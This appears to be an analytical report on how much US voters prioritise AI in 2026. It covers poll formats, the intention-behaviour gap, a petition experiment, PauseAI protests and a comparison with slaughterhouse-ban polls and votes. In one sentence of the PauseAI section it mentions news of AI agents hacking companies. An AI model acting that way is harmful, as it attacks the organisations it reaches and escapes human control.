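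Far more voters call health care important than call AI important, and a shortage of news about AI can't be the reason. In June, the communications firm Narrative Strategies (2026) found that 48% of registered voters had recently seen, read or heard "a lot" about AI, compared with 36% for health care costs.

Another explanation is that voters can't act on their worry by choosing between candidates, because the candidates look alike on AI. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. If this explanation is right, AI could become more important to voters as soon as one party takes a clear side, whereas if Jain is right, voters will first have to experience harm directly.

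Some of the 27% may also not believe, or not firmly believe, what they told the pollster. Someone who expected AI to kill everyone would surely be more likely than other people to make it a top issue, unless they thought it would happen long after their death. The Argument's figures show almost no such difference.

### From 3% to 56%

In October, 3% of voters told NBC News that AI data centres were the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). On 3 November, 56% of midterm voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Gage's *The AI factions* (2026), which takes the figure from coverage of NBC's exit poll. The gap is not good evidence of a large shift in opinion, because the first question asked for the single most important issue and the second asked how much one issue mattered.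 The table below adds other results from the same year, including one from Pew Research Center's *Economic issues are top of mind for voters in the midterms* (2026) and two from EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

| Poll (2026) | What respondents did | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, July | Named one issue they wanted candidates to talk about | Under 4% |
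| NBC News, October, in Reason | Gave the most important issue facing the country | 3% (AI data centres) |
| The Argument, May–June, in Jain | Gave their top two issues | 6% |
| Gallup, October, in EconoTimes | Rated each issue's importance to their vote | 30% "extremely important" (data-centre construction) |
| AP-NORC, October, in EconoTimes | Said which issues were among the most important to their vote | 35% |
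| NBC exit poll, November, in Gage | Said how big a factor AI and data centres were | 56% "crucial" or "major" |

Pew asked people to name, in their own words, the one issue they would most like to hear their local candidates for Congress discuss. Economic answers came from 29% of registered voters, including 15% who named the cost of living. Another 9% named government ethics and reform, 7% immigration and 5% health care. Pew lists every answer that at least 4% gave, and AI is not among them. AP-NORC's *2026* (2025) describes a similar question from December 2025, which let 1,146 adults each name up to five priorities for the government. About seven in ten mentioned the economy, 44% immigration and 41% health care. AI does not appear among the leading priorities there either.

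An open-ended question records what comes to mind unprompted, so nobody can pick AI just because it is on a list. But the pollster's staff then have to sort the answers into categories, as they did when The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked registered voters in early October for their most important issue. Staff will probably put "my electric bill" under the cost of living, even if the respondent blames a data centre for it, and they might put a fear of losing a job to a chatbot under jobs.

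Questions like this produce low figures for almost every issue. Only 5% named health care in Pew's July poll, but when Pew asked voters three months later to rate health care by itself, 68% called it very important to their vote. So the gap between AI's figures in the table isn't evidence that people are especially confused about AI.

The Argument's question asks each voter to choose two issues, so AI can gain a place only if another issue loses one. The result also depends on which options the pollster offers. In February, Rasmussen Reports asked likely voters which of eight issues, from the economy to climate change, "will be most important in determining your vote". AI was not one of the eight, so nobody could choose it (Rasmussen Reports, *Questions*, 2026). NBC's October figure has a milder form of this problem because it covers AI data centres. A parent who worries mainly about chatbots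 in schools might well have chosen something else.

Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in a Blue Rose Research survey from early 2026, but had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. It had overtaken guns, climate change, child care, gas prices and abortion. This is the best evidence that AI's importance is growing, because it follows one list over time. But the ranking doesn't show how far AI was behind the issues above it. AI can also climb when other issues fall, and the share of people naming abortion or women's rights in AP-NORC's open-ended question fell from 16% to 4% in a year. AI's lead over gas prices may not have lasted either. *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) reports that concern about gas and energy prices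 was growing by the autumn.

### Rating issues one at a time

Pollsters get much higher figures when they ask people to rate each issue separately, because people can call any number of issues important. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) uses this format and reports the share of registered voters who called each issue "very important" to their vote. The economy got 84%, the future of democracy 73%, health care 68%, education 62%, immigration 59% and foreign policy 57%. These shares add up to 403%, so voters called about four of the six issues very important on average.

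In the AP-NORC poll, 35% counted AI among the most important issues in their vote, compared with 85% for the economy, 69% for health care and 64% for the war in Iran. Although 35% would look high by itself, AI was well behind these other issues.

Gallup's survey of 1–19 October used a stricter measure, counting only respondents who called an issue "extremely important". Data-centre construction got that rating from 30% and Iran from 47%. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, health care and the Iran war led the list, and that Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did. If Democrats rate data centres higher on such a scale, this may be partly because they rated most issues higher this year. Like NBC's October figure, the 30% is about data centres rather than AI itself, and someone very worried about runaway AI might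 not care where the next one is built.

NBC's exit poll asked about this subject without comparing it with other issues. The 56% combines the answers "crucial" and "major" from people who had just voted after a campaign full of advertisements about it. Gage describes the subject as AI and data centres, while Reason describes it as AI data centres, which would make it narrower. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) likewise reports that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial issue. Knox's *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (2026) reports that voters in NBC's exit polls, too, were most concerned about the economy.

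Voters leaving a polling station can easily agree that an issue was a major factor in their vote, even if they would have voted the same way without it. CBS found that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their own area, but that Republicans still voted overwhelmingly for their party.

Ruth, the invented bookkeeper, would answer an open-ended question with "rent", and if allowed a second answer she would add her mother's care. Asked to rate AI by itself, she might call it very important, and after voting she might call it a major factor. Tom, the illustrator who would change parties over AI, would be counted as someone who finds it important in every format, so only questions that force a choice can distinguish him from Ruth.

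Asking many questions about AI before the question on top issues can also raise AI's score. An Economist/YouGov poll of 1,623 citizens on 20–23 November largely avoided this. In its list of results, the question on the most important issue is second and the one on the pace of AI is 39th.

### What could make AI matter more to voters

Data centres are the best example so far of an AI-related issue becoming important quickly. Reason describes them as having been "a practical non-issue" as recently as 2025. By September 2026, 72% of Americans told Quinnipiac they opposed an AI data centre in their community, and 21% supported one. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that worry about AI's effect on the environment had also grown over the year. EconoTimes quotes Tamilla Triantoro, who teaches business analytics at Quinnipiac,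 as saying AI "faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address". This supports Jain's view that people react to what they can see.

Reason, a libertarian magazine that favours data centres, says voters mainly fear that data centres will raise electricity prices. It argues that anger about data centres is "clearly" feeding the wider anger about the cost of living, which was the leading concern in NBC's October poll. If so, the 3% who named data centres would understate their importance. The link is plausible, but the poll doesn't establish it, because rent and petrol alone could have put the cost of living at the top of the list.

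In New Jersey's 2025 election for governor, about six in ten voters called electricity costs a major problem where they lived, and those voters split about evenly between the two candidates, Good Morning America (2025) reports. So a problem can trouble most voters without giving either candidate an advantage. WHYY's *In Election 2025, the economy's still the main thing* (2025) describes a separate Associated Press survey that found about as many people troubled by their utility bills. Neither result shows how many people blamed AI for their bills.

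Job losses might raise AI's importance more than electricity bills do, since losing a job is much worse than paying a higher bill, but the evidence is indirect. The Argument found that voters opposed banning automation in most industries. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, which already have the most exposure to AI. This fits the idea that visible effects make people want action. But the comparison is between industries, so it doesn't show that people who have lost work to AI care more about the issue than people who haven't.

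Blue Rose found that nearly four in five people were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI job losses. Gizmodo suggests that this helps explain AI's climb up the rankings. That is possible, but a high level of concern at one moment can't explain a rise. Mass lay-offs also might not show up under "AI", because a worker who loses her job to software may well tell a pollster that her top issue is the economy.

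The evidence is weakest on whether an accident would make AI more important to the public. Yank-Jacobs fears that it would take a crisis to change how much people care. The abortion ruling shows that a single event can do this, but it took away an existing right, unlike a narrowly contained disaster at a company. AP-NORC's later figures for abortion also suggest that the effect can fade within a few years. The Argument's 6% predates the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, but the October figures come from different questions, so comparing them can't show whether the break-in made AI more important to voters.

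### Which measure should a legislator heed?

Legislators deciding what to work on first should look at survey questions that make people choose between issues, because legislative time is also limited. On those questions, AI ranks far below living costs and health care. Senior congressional staff seem to know this. In a spring survey reported in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 93% of them put inflation and the cost of living among the three issues that would matter most to voters, and 6% put AI and data centres among them.

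The same figures are a poor guide for legislators deciding how to vote on a proposal that has already arrived. They can lose votes by taking the unpopular side even if few people rank the issue first. For that decision, the most useful survey question names something a politician might do. Kiley and colleagues report that 61% of voters dislike elected officials who support building data centres in their area, while 8% like them. Even among Republican voters, 44% dislike such officials and 14% like them. This question also prompts people to think about the subject, but it lets them answer in either direction, and far more choose dislike. It still doesn't show how many would change their vote.

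A legislator who could follow only one number should follow the share of registered voters who put AI among their top two issues, measured with the same list every few months. That share is 6%, or roughly 10 million people, which is enough to matter in close races if they vote on it. The legislator would also have to find out what these voters want. Most of them don't expect AI to end humanity, so a bill about extinction might not interest them.

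## Does worry about AI change what people do?

A voter who puts AI among her top two issues may still never act on it. Psychologists call the difference between what people say they will do and what they do the intention-behaviour gap. They have studied it mainly in everyday matters such as exercise and taking medicine, but their results give a rough idea of how much action to expect from the majorities who tell pollsters they worry about AI.

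### From intention to action

The usual measure is the correlation between what people intend and what they later do. A correlation of 0 means that intentions are useless for predicting behaviour, and 1 means that they predict it perfectly. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, report an average of 0.53 across 422 studies. Prestwich et al. (2015) describe the same result, from 82,107 people, as the share of the variation in behaviour that intentions account for, which is the square of the correlation:

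0.53² = 0.28, or 28%

If half of a group intends to do something and half ends up doing it, a correlation of 0.53 between intention and action means that about 77 in 100 of those who intended to act would do so, compared with 23 in 100 of the rest.

That is a strong link by the standards of psychology, but some of it may come from people who already have a habit and intend to keep it. Campaigners need to know whether changing people's intentions changes their behaviour. In *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006), Webb and Sheeran reviewed 47 experiments in which researchers had strengthened the intentions of a randomly chosen group. Raising intentions by 0.66 standard deviations raised behaviour by 0.36.

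Most of the gap between intention and action comes from people who mean to act and then don't. In the exercise studies pooled in *How big is the physical activity intention-behaviour gap?*, 48% of people who intended to exercise did not follow through. Some of these people forget. Sheeran and Webb cite an experiment in which, after a five-second delay, 8% of healthy young people forgot what they had intended to do, and 24% forgot when they were distracted.

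People act on their intentions more often when the act is easy and the goal is specific. It also helps if the intention comes from their own beliefs rather than social pressure, and if they expect to regret doing nothing. The best single predictor of whether they will act is how stable the intention is over time. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* (2022) likewise links strong intentions to stability and better prediction of behavior. But people may do less when others notice an intention tied to the kind of person they want to be, because being noticed can make them feel they are already that person.

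Most AI polls ask about attitudes, such as whether AI is moving too fast, rather than intentions, and attitudes predict behaviour less well. *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* (Wallace, Paulson and colleagues, 2005) pooled 797 studies and found a correlation of 0.41 between attitudes and behaviour for an act of average difficulty under average social pressure. The correlation fell to 0.30 when both the difficulty and the pressure to act were well above average. Going on a march, or refusing a tool that the rest of the office uses, is probably harder than the average act in those studies.

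Opinions about sentient machines are even less directly connected to behaviour. Respondents to the AIMS survey who agree that sentient AIs deserve respect are giving a view about what the machines are owed, not what they themselves will do. Few respondents think such an AI exists, so most, in their own view, have never had the chance to treat one well or badly. The survey by Dreksler and colleagues also recorded opinions about protecting such systems but did not observe how anyone treated one.

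### Using AI while worrying about it

In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues found that 63% of US adults thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. In the same survey, 49% used chatbots, including 24% who used them every day. In 2024, 33% used them, but Pew has since changed the question, so the size of the rise is approximate. Most people also read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure.

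Some people must belong to both groups. At least

63 + 49 − 100 = 12%

of adults use chatbots and also think AI is advancing too quickly. If users are as likely as everyone else to think so, the true figure is about 31%.

Someone can use AI and want it slowed down without being a hypocrite. Ruth, the invented bookkeeper, wants the government to slow AI down but drafts her letters with a chatbot. If she stopped, she would lose an hour a week and the company that makes the chatbot would not notice. A driver who wants a lower speed limit is in much the same position when everyone else on the motorway is doing 70.

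Many people have little choice about how AI affects their work. Among employed adults, 38% use chatbots for tasks at work, including both enthusiasts and people whose managers expect them to. Tom, the invented illustrator, could stop using image generators, but his former clients would still use them.

People who support banning slaughterhouses but eat meat could use the same defence, so it shouldn't excuse everything. It explains why worried people keep using AI, but not why they would skip a political action that takes two minutes. The figures on use are also a poor test of whether worry changes behaviour, because the 51% who don't use chatbots include people who refuse on principle and people who have never felt the need.

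### What happened to a petition

Signing a petition is a better test because it is quick and doesn't require giving up a useful tool. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested whether political speeches about AI make people more willing to sign one. In October and early November 2024, they surveyed 11,418 adults through Cint, a marketplace for online survey panels: 3,979 in the United States, 3,701 in Germany and 3,738 in Italy. Each sample matched its country's population on age, gender and region.

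The researchers randomly assigned each person to read one of three short statements by an imaginary politician, or none. In the optimistic statement, the politician said automation and AI would create jobs and promised to promote them. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer jobs and lower wages and promised to protect workers. In the balanced one, the politician said the effects were uncertain and promised to do both. Respondents had to answer questions about the text correctly before they could continue.

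They then said whether politicians should intervene, and whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions that matched the three statements. The study counts this stated willingness to sign as mobilisation. Among people who had read nothing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign. The table gives the difference from that group in percentage points.

| Statement | Wants intervention, all countries | Willing to sign, all countries | Willing to sign, US | Willing to sign, Germany | Willing to sign, Italy |
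|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 | −5.1 | −1.4 | −1.9 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 | −5.1 | −2.2 | −3.0 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +0.8 | +2.4 | +1.2 | −0.7 |

Chance could easily change willingness to sign by up to about 2.5 points in the combined sample, or about 4 points in a single country, so the fall is statistically clear only in the combined sample and in the United States. Battiston and colleagues found no significant difference between the countries, so the effect may be similar in all three but harder to detect in the smaller single-country samples.

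The speeches moved opinion in the expected direction. The pessimistic speech also raised the share of people who mentioned job losses by 12.1 points. Battiston and colleagues conclude that making AI a political issue reduces engagement, and that politicians may therefore be right to wait. This is too broad, because the pessimistic speech, the one most like a real campaign against AI, did not reduce willingness to sign. People who have just read that AI will bring new jobs are understandably less inclined to sign a petition against it. The fall in willingness after the balanced speech is harder to explain, and it came mostly from the optimistic petition.

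The pessimistic speech produced the most discouraging result for anyone hoping to turn worry into action. It increased demand for government intervention by almost 7 points, but willingness to sign barely changed, though the margin of error allows for a rise of about 3 points. The speech raised willingness to sign by 6.7 points among people over 65, but the researchers looked at many subgroups, and a few large differences would appear by chance.

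The effect on opinion did not last either. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the respondents again a couple of months later, the groups no longer differed in the policies they wanted. About half said they had become or would become politically active on the subject, but for most of them this meant talking to family, friends and colleagues.

### Saying and signing

The experiment also recorded actual signatures. Across the whole sample, 43% said they would sign a petition, and about 3% (320 people) did, or roughly one signer for every 15 people who had said yes. With a gap that large, the correlation between saying yes and signing can't be higher than about 0.2, even if everyone who signed had said they would. The average correlation of 0.53 from the psychological research is therefore far too high for this kind of political promise.

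Inconvenience explains some of the shortfall. The link to Change.org came on the last screen of the survey, and people had to go to another website and make their support public to sign. The researchers had wanted to show the link as soon as people said they would sign, but the polling company did not allow it. The researchers also could not match signatures to the speeches people had read, so the table shows effects on stated intentions only.

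People who were hopeful about AI seem to have been the least likely to follow through on signing a petition. In the group that read no speech, about a quarter of those willing to sign chose the optimistic petition, but it received only 12% of the actual signatures. The balanced petition received 52% and the pessimistic one 36%.

Battiston and colleagues calculate that the same rate of signing across the US population would produce 6.8 million signatures. Reaching that total, however, would require surveying the whole country about AI and giving each person a link to the petition at the end.

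### Which danger would move people?

The petitions in that experiment were about work and the economy. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, compared these concerns with others, including human extinction. They wanted to find which messages about AI would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Respondents answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and the least persuasive of four randomly chosen messages, so each person saw each message about three times.

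Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children, which were the most consistent. Messages about existential risk did worst on average and ranked last or second-last in most groups, though they ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues, who want the public to press for regulation, recommend starting with harms that people can picture and building up to rules that would also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

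The method is good at ranking messages because people can't call all of them persuasive. For the same reason, it can't measure how many people any message would move. The six themes would still be ranked from first to last if all of them, or none, could bring large numbers of people out to protest. The study also recorded what people thought would make them act, but didn't test whether they would. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs, but they rarely saw the threat as a political matter and thought it was up to them to retrain.

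Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at Google searches, which are a form of behavior. Worldwide searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when prominent researchers signed a statement on the risk, but remained rare. Searches for "AI suicide" rose far higher following news reports of people who had killed themselves after using chatbots, and searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time in August 2025. This fits the ranking, although many people who search for a shocking story are only curious.

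A year later, warnings of extinction did lead people to join a campaign. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people joined the British branch of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, within days in September 2026. They signed up after news of AI agents hacking companies and warnings of a 10% chance of human extinction by the end of the decade. The group's first protest, in 2023, drew two people.

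The two results can both be right. Even 90,000 people would be less than 0.2% of British adults, so a message can have little effect on the average person and still persuade enough people to form a movement. By then people could also connect the warning to a real attack, which made the danger easier to picture.

### From joining to marching

On 21 November PauseAI marched from the BBC's headquarters in London to Downing Street. Anadolu Ajansı's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* reported hundreds of marchers, while CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* reported about a thousand. If the group had gained only 20,000 supporters in September and every marcher was one of them, at most one in 20 of the new supporters marched. Many of them presumably live far from London, and people can join a campaign without intending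 to march.

American protests have also been small compared with the level of concern in polls. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) reports about two dozen people outside a technology conference on 17 September. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reports that activists held a nationwide protest in October, including a rally at OpenAI's headquarters.

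Low turnout at protests doesn't show that worry about AI is insincere, because most people with a grievance never protest about it. According to *The social psychology of protest* (van Stekelenburg and Klandermans, 2013), people are most likely to take part when they think protest will work without demanding too much of them, and when they identify with the group it is for. Both conditions are weak for AI, because most Americans doubt that the government can regulate it effectively, and people worried about AI are a much looser group than a trade union or a town.

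Distrust can also lead people to protest. Van Stekelenburg and Klandermans report that cynics are the most active of all when they feel unfairly treated and the least active when they feel fairly treated. Tom, who has lost commissions and blames the companies that took his style, is more likely to protest than Ruth, who doubts that politicians will do much.

Klandermans and Oegema, who studied the Dutch peace movement, give four reasons why people stay away from a demonstration: they don't sympathise with the cause, nobody tries to recruit them, they aren't motivated, or something prevents them from going. Opinion polls on AI mostly measure sympathy. Recruitment may matter just as much, since Walgrave and Klandermans (2010) note that nobody in the Dutch study took part unless the organisers had reached them. If so, the tens of thousands of people PauseAI can now contact may matter more than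 the thousand or so who marched.

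## What happened when support for banning slaughterhouses was tested?

In October 2017, the Sentience Institute surveyed an Ipsos sample of Americans and found that 47% of those with an opinion supported a ban on slaughterhouses, even though more than nine in ten Americans eat meat. The survey used the same agree-disagree format as the institute's later AIMS survey. Other researchers have since reworded the question, and people in several places have voted on actual bans. Their results help show how far agreement in a survey like AIMS can be trusted.

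Anthis (2017), in *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey 2017*, surveyed 1,094 adults. Of those with an opinion, 48.9% supported a ban on factory farming, 47.4% a ban on slaughterhouses and 32.5% a ban on all animal farming, with a margin of error of 3.6 points. Support for a slaughterhouse ban was above the range of 15% to 42% that the researchers had recorded as their prediction before the survey. Ladak and Anthis (2022), in *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey*, repeated the survey with 1,532 adults in 2021 and found similar support for a slaughterhouse ban, at 49.1%.

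Nearly all the 2017 respondents also agreed with a statement that sits badly with a ban. It described eating animals as "a personal choice" and added that nobody had the right to tell the respondent what to choose. Of those with an opinion, 97.5% agreed. If the two percentages describe roughly the same people, at least

47.4 + 97.5 − 100 = 44.9%

must have agreed with both statements. That is about 95% of the people who wanted to ban slaughterhouses.

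Sentience Institute's explanation, in *New poll shows majority uncomfortable with animal farming* (2017), is that someone can eat turkey at Thanksgiving and still want society as a whole to move away from animal farming. That is consistent, as is using a chatbot while wanting the government to slow AI down. But it doesn't explain the answers about personal choice, because a ban would take that choice away from everybody.

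### Asking what a ban would mean

Bailey Norwood and Susan Murray of Oklahoma State University thought the institute's figure "frankly seemed outrageous" and suspected that some people didn't know what a slaughterhouse was. They put the same statements to their own online sample of at least 1,000 people (Norwood and Murray 2018, *Food Demand Survey*). 47% agreed with a ban, compared with 42% in the institute's survey when people with no opinion are counted.

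They then asked the supporters whether they had been aware that slaughterhouses are where livestock are killed and processed, and that without them "you would not be able to consume meat". About 27% of the supporters said they had not. Norwood and Murray counted those people as opponents, which gives

47 × (1 − 0.271) = 34%

The 34% is a recalculation, because respondents were not asked the original question again. It could be too low, since some of those who had misunderstood might still have wanted a ban. It is more probably too high, because it is embarrassing to admit that you didn't understand something you have just agreed with. About 12% of the sample said they would be very likely to join a demonstration against factory farming if a friend asked them, equivalent to about 30 million American adults.

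Norwood and Murray suspected that earlier questions, such as one about discomfort with the way the food industry uses animals, had made people more sympathetic to a ban. Britton and Norwood tested this in *Can Identity Theory Improve Survey Design?* (2022), using 2,354 volunteers surveyed in 2019. Some answered questions about the treatment of animals before the questions about bans, and others answered them afterwards. The order made almost no difference, and a typical change in the preceding questions moved agreement by about 0.06 points on a seven-point scale.

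Changing the statement itself had a larger effect. About half the respondents saw the institute's wording, while the rest saw "I support a ban on slaughterhouses and will stop eating meat". In a rough tally of part of the data, an outside researcher found that 26% agreed with the original and 18% with the longer version, though Norwood could not confirm these figures. With about 760 people in each group, chance could produce a difference of roughly 4 points, so the 8-point drop is probably real.

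The fall from 47% to 26% for the *same* statement comes largely from the answer scale. Britton and Norwood let people choose "neither agree nor disagree", and 37% did. The institute's scale had no middle option, and only 11% chose "no opinion" on slaughterhouses. Among people who took a side in the later survey, support was

26.5 ÷ (26.5 + 36.5) = 42%

which is not far below the institute's 47%. For the longer statement the equivalent figure is 24%.

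The longer statement is a flawed test because it combines two questions. A vegetarian has no meat to give up, and a meat-eater might want a ban without intending to stop eating meat before it takes effect. Still, the addition raised disagreement from 37% to 58%, apparently by moving many people from neutral to opposed.

### Giving people both sides

In July 2022 Rethink Priorities ran a survey that was closer to a political campaign, described in its report *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming*. Researchers told 700 Americans that some members of Congress were proposing to make slaughterhouses illegal, and explained what slaughterhouses are. All respondents read that supporters think killing animals is wrong and can't be done humanely, and that opponents defend people's right to eat meat and regard existing practices as humane and affordable. Only half the respondents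 were asked to explain their answer.

Support was 20.4% in the group that did not have to give reasons and 7.9% in the group that did. This is only weak evidence that support falls sharply when people have to explain themselves. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from 11.0% to 34.7% for the first group and from 4.3% to 14.0% for the second. Before weighting, the figures were 16.5% and 11.5%, and that 5-point gap is about as much as chance could produce with 350 people in each group.

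A larger survey that August and September asked all 2,698 respondents to explain their answer and found 15.7% support (interval 13.0% to 18.8%), about twice the earlier 7.9%. Rethink Priorities suggests that the survey's many questions about rodent poison may have raised support by making people more sympathetic to animals. Even so, 15.7% is the better estimate because the sample was much bigger.

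| Survey | What people were asked | Support (95% interval) | Oppose | No side taken | Support among those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience Institute, 2017 | Agree or disagree with a ban | 42% (38–46) | 47% | 11% | 47% |
| Britton and Norwood, 2019 | Same statement, with a neutral option | 26% (23–30) | 37% | 37% | 42% |
| Britton and Norwood, 2019 | "...and will stop eating meat" | 18% (15–21) | 58% | 24% | 24% |
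| Rethink Priorities, July 2022 | Both sides' arguments | 20% (11–35) | 63% | 17% | 25% |
| Rethink Priorities, July 2022 | Both sides' arguments, explain your answer | 8% (4–14) | 75% | 17% | 9% |
| Rethink Priorities, August–September 2022 | Both sides' arguments, explain your answer | 16% (13–19) | 68% | 17% | 19% |

The intervals for Britton and Norwood come from the formula for a simple random sample, so they are too narrow for a survey of volunteers.

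When the question made clear that a ban concerned meat, support among those taking a side was between 9% and 25%. It is harder to know which change mattered most, because Rethink Priorities changed several things at once from the institute's survey. It defined the term, described a bill in Congress, gave arguments, offered "support" and "oppose" instead of degrees of agreement, and recruited through Prolific. The change of panel could explain part of the drop, since support for banning sentient AI was also lower on Prolific than on Ipsos, but only by 9 points.

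The arguments people read probably mattered as well. Many meat-eaters would reject the claim that killing animals is always wrong, even if they dislike how farms treat them. In 2021 the Sentience Institute asked about banning all animal farming and gave arguments for both sides, but its case for the ban was about reducing harm and moving to plant-based and cultured foods. The average answer was 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 6, slightly in favour of a ban. Hearing from opponents doesn't always eliminate support for a radical proposal, and a campaign's choice of argument could make a large difference.

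Another likely cause of the institute's high figures is acquiescence, the tendency of respondents to agree with whatever statement they are given. Researchers can check for this because the institute's survey series now includes the reverse statement, "I oppose a ban on slaughterhouses", according to Our World in Data's *Bans on factory farming and slaughterhouses* (2026).

### How people voted

On 5 November 2024, Denver voters rejected a ban on slaughterhouses within the city. The unofficial results in Denver7's *Denver's only slaughterhouse survives as voters reject Initiated Ordinance 309* were 64.26% against and 35.74% in favor. The advocacy group Pro-Animal Future had initiated the measure. The Colorado Sun (2024) reports that it would have closed one employee-owned plant with 160 jobs by the start of 2026 and required the city to give affected residents priority for job training.

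Voters in Sonoma County, California, rejected a ban on large animal farms the same day by a much wider margin. Measure J would have set up retraining for farm workers and given the farms three years to phase out their operations, according to Ballotpedia's *Sonoma County, California, Measure J, Concentrated Animal Feeding Operations Initiative (November 2024)*. It would have affected 21 farms. Before counting had finished, the student newspaper Sonoma State Star reported 15% in favour and 85% against.

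NorthBay biz's *Lessons from ‘J’ school* reports a final count of 36,268 votes in favour. Sonoma County's *Official Election Results* (2024) records 255,648 people voting in the election, so about 14% of them supported the measure. The petition to put it on the ballot had drawn about 37,000 signatures, slightly more than the votes it received. Support may have fallen during the campaign, as opponents infer from this, but people also sign petitions because they think voters should decide or because they want to end the conversation with the person collecting signatures.

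| Vote | What the measure would do | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts, 2016 | Ban tight cages for hens, calves and pigs, and the sale of products from them | 78% |
| California, 2018 | Set minimum space for the same animals, and ban sales from farms that give less | 63% |
| Sioux Falls, South Dakota, 2022 | Ban new slaughterhouses in the city | 48% |
| Denver, 2024 | Ban fur products | 42% (partial count) |
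| Switzerland, 2022 | End factory farming over up to 25 years, with rules for imports too | 37% |
| Denver, 2024 | Ban slaughterhouses in the city | 36% |
| Sonoma County, 2024 | Phase out large animal farms within three years | 15% |

Local votes can't show exactly how wrong a national poll was. Denver and Sonoma County are both strongly Democratic, and *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey* (Ladak and Anthis, 2021) found that people on the left are more opposed to animal farming, so these measures would probably have done worse nationwide. A city ban is also easier to support than a national one, because Denver's residents could have kept buying meat from elsewhere.

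The Denver result lies between the institute's 47% and the 19% from Rethink Priorities' larger survey. In Sonoma County, support was less than a third of the institute's 2017 figure for banning factory farming. Polls still find high support for banning factory farming. Social Change Lab's *Knowledge and attitudes to factory farming practices in the UK and US* reports that 45% of US respondents and 56% of UK respondents favour a ban, although the issue has low salience. Few people have thought much about factory farming before a campaign begins, so opponents of a ban could change many minds.

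### Why cage bans passed

The successful cage bans in California and Massachusetts targeted practices most people already disliked and let them keep eating eggs and pork, at a somewhat higher price. *Public Acceptability Of Standard U.S. Animal Agriculture Practices*, a survey by the animal advocacy research group Faunalytics, found that between 82% and 85% of the US public oppose close confinement and the killing of male chicks. The bans received 63% and 78% of the vote, so in these cases the polling was a fair guide to how people voted.

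Many people who voted for the cage bans must have been buying eggs from caged hens. Rethink Priorities cites research on this "vote-buy gap", in which people vote to ban a product they buy. They have the same defence as worried people who use chatbots, since one shopper makes almost no difference to the hens, while a law makes every producer change at once. What people buy is therefore a poor guide to how they will vote on a moderate measure.

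In the 2017 survey, 75% of those with an opinion believed that their own meat, dairy and eggs usually came from humanely treated animals. People who believe this can vote to ban cages without expecting the food they buy to change, but they can't expect the same of a ban on all slaughterhouses.

Sweeping bans also hurt easily identified groups that have good reason to organise against them. In Denver, these included the 160 people at the plant. *The National Provisioner*, a meat-industry magazine, cites a university study's estimate that the ban could cost the local economy up to $861 million and threaten more than 2,700 jobs. According to the official argument against Measure J, reproduced in KQED's *Sonoma County Measures*, the measure would close family farms more than a century old and raise food prices. KQED reported after the vote that it would have forced the largest local suppliers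 of two well-known dairy brands to close or shrink.

Measure J's opponents raised more than $1.7 million, according to Ag Alert's *Sonoma County farmers celebrate Measure J defeat*. That is over $5 for each registered voter, but money alone is unlikely to explain a defeat by 70 points. The opponents also had a sympathetic message, because the farmers were neighbours and could say that they treated their animals well.

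Denver's fur ban shows that a ban can fail even when it would barely inconvenience most consumers. Most residents could easily live without new fur, but the measure lost, with 42% in favour in a partial count reported by Westword. It did better than the slaughterhouse ban on the same ballot, as one would expect if personal inconvenience matters to voters. Some voters may have been thinking of shopkeepers, or disliked the city telling people what to buy.

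A ban may win more support if it spares existing businesses. In a 2023 poll for the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals, cited by Sentient Media, 75% favoured a ban on new factory farms. The closest real vote was in Sioux Falls, where a ban on new slaughterhouses won 48%. But the group behind that measure mainly objected to having a plant nearby and accepted slaughterhouses outside the city, so the result is weak evidence of concern for animals.

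### Does the comparison hold for AI?

Most people would give up less under a pause in AI development than under a ban on slaughterhouses. They could keep using the chatbots they have, and many don't want more powerful ones. People also have less reason to hide their real opinion of a pause, because wanting AI development to continue is a respectable view, while few people like to defend factory farming to a stranger.

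In wording tests on Prolific in 2023, 51% of respondents still backed a six-month AI pause when the question mentioned both sides, compared with 16% for banning slaughterhouses.

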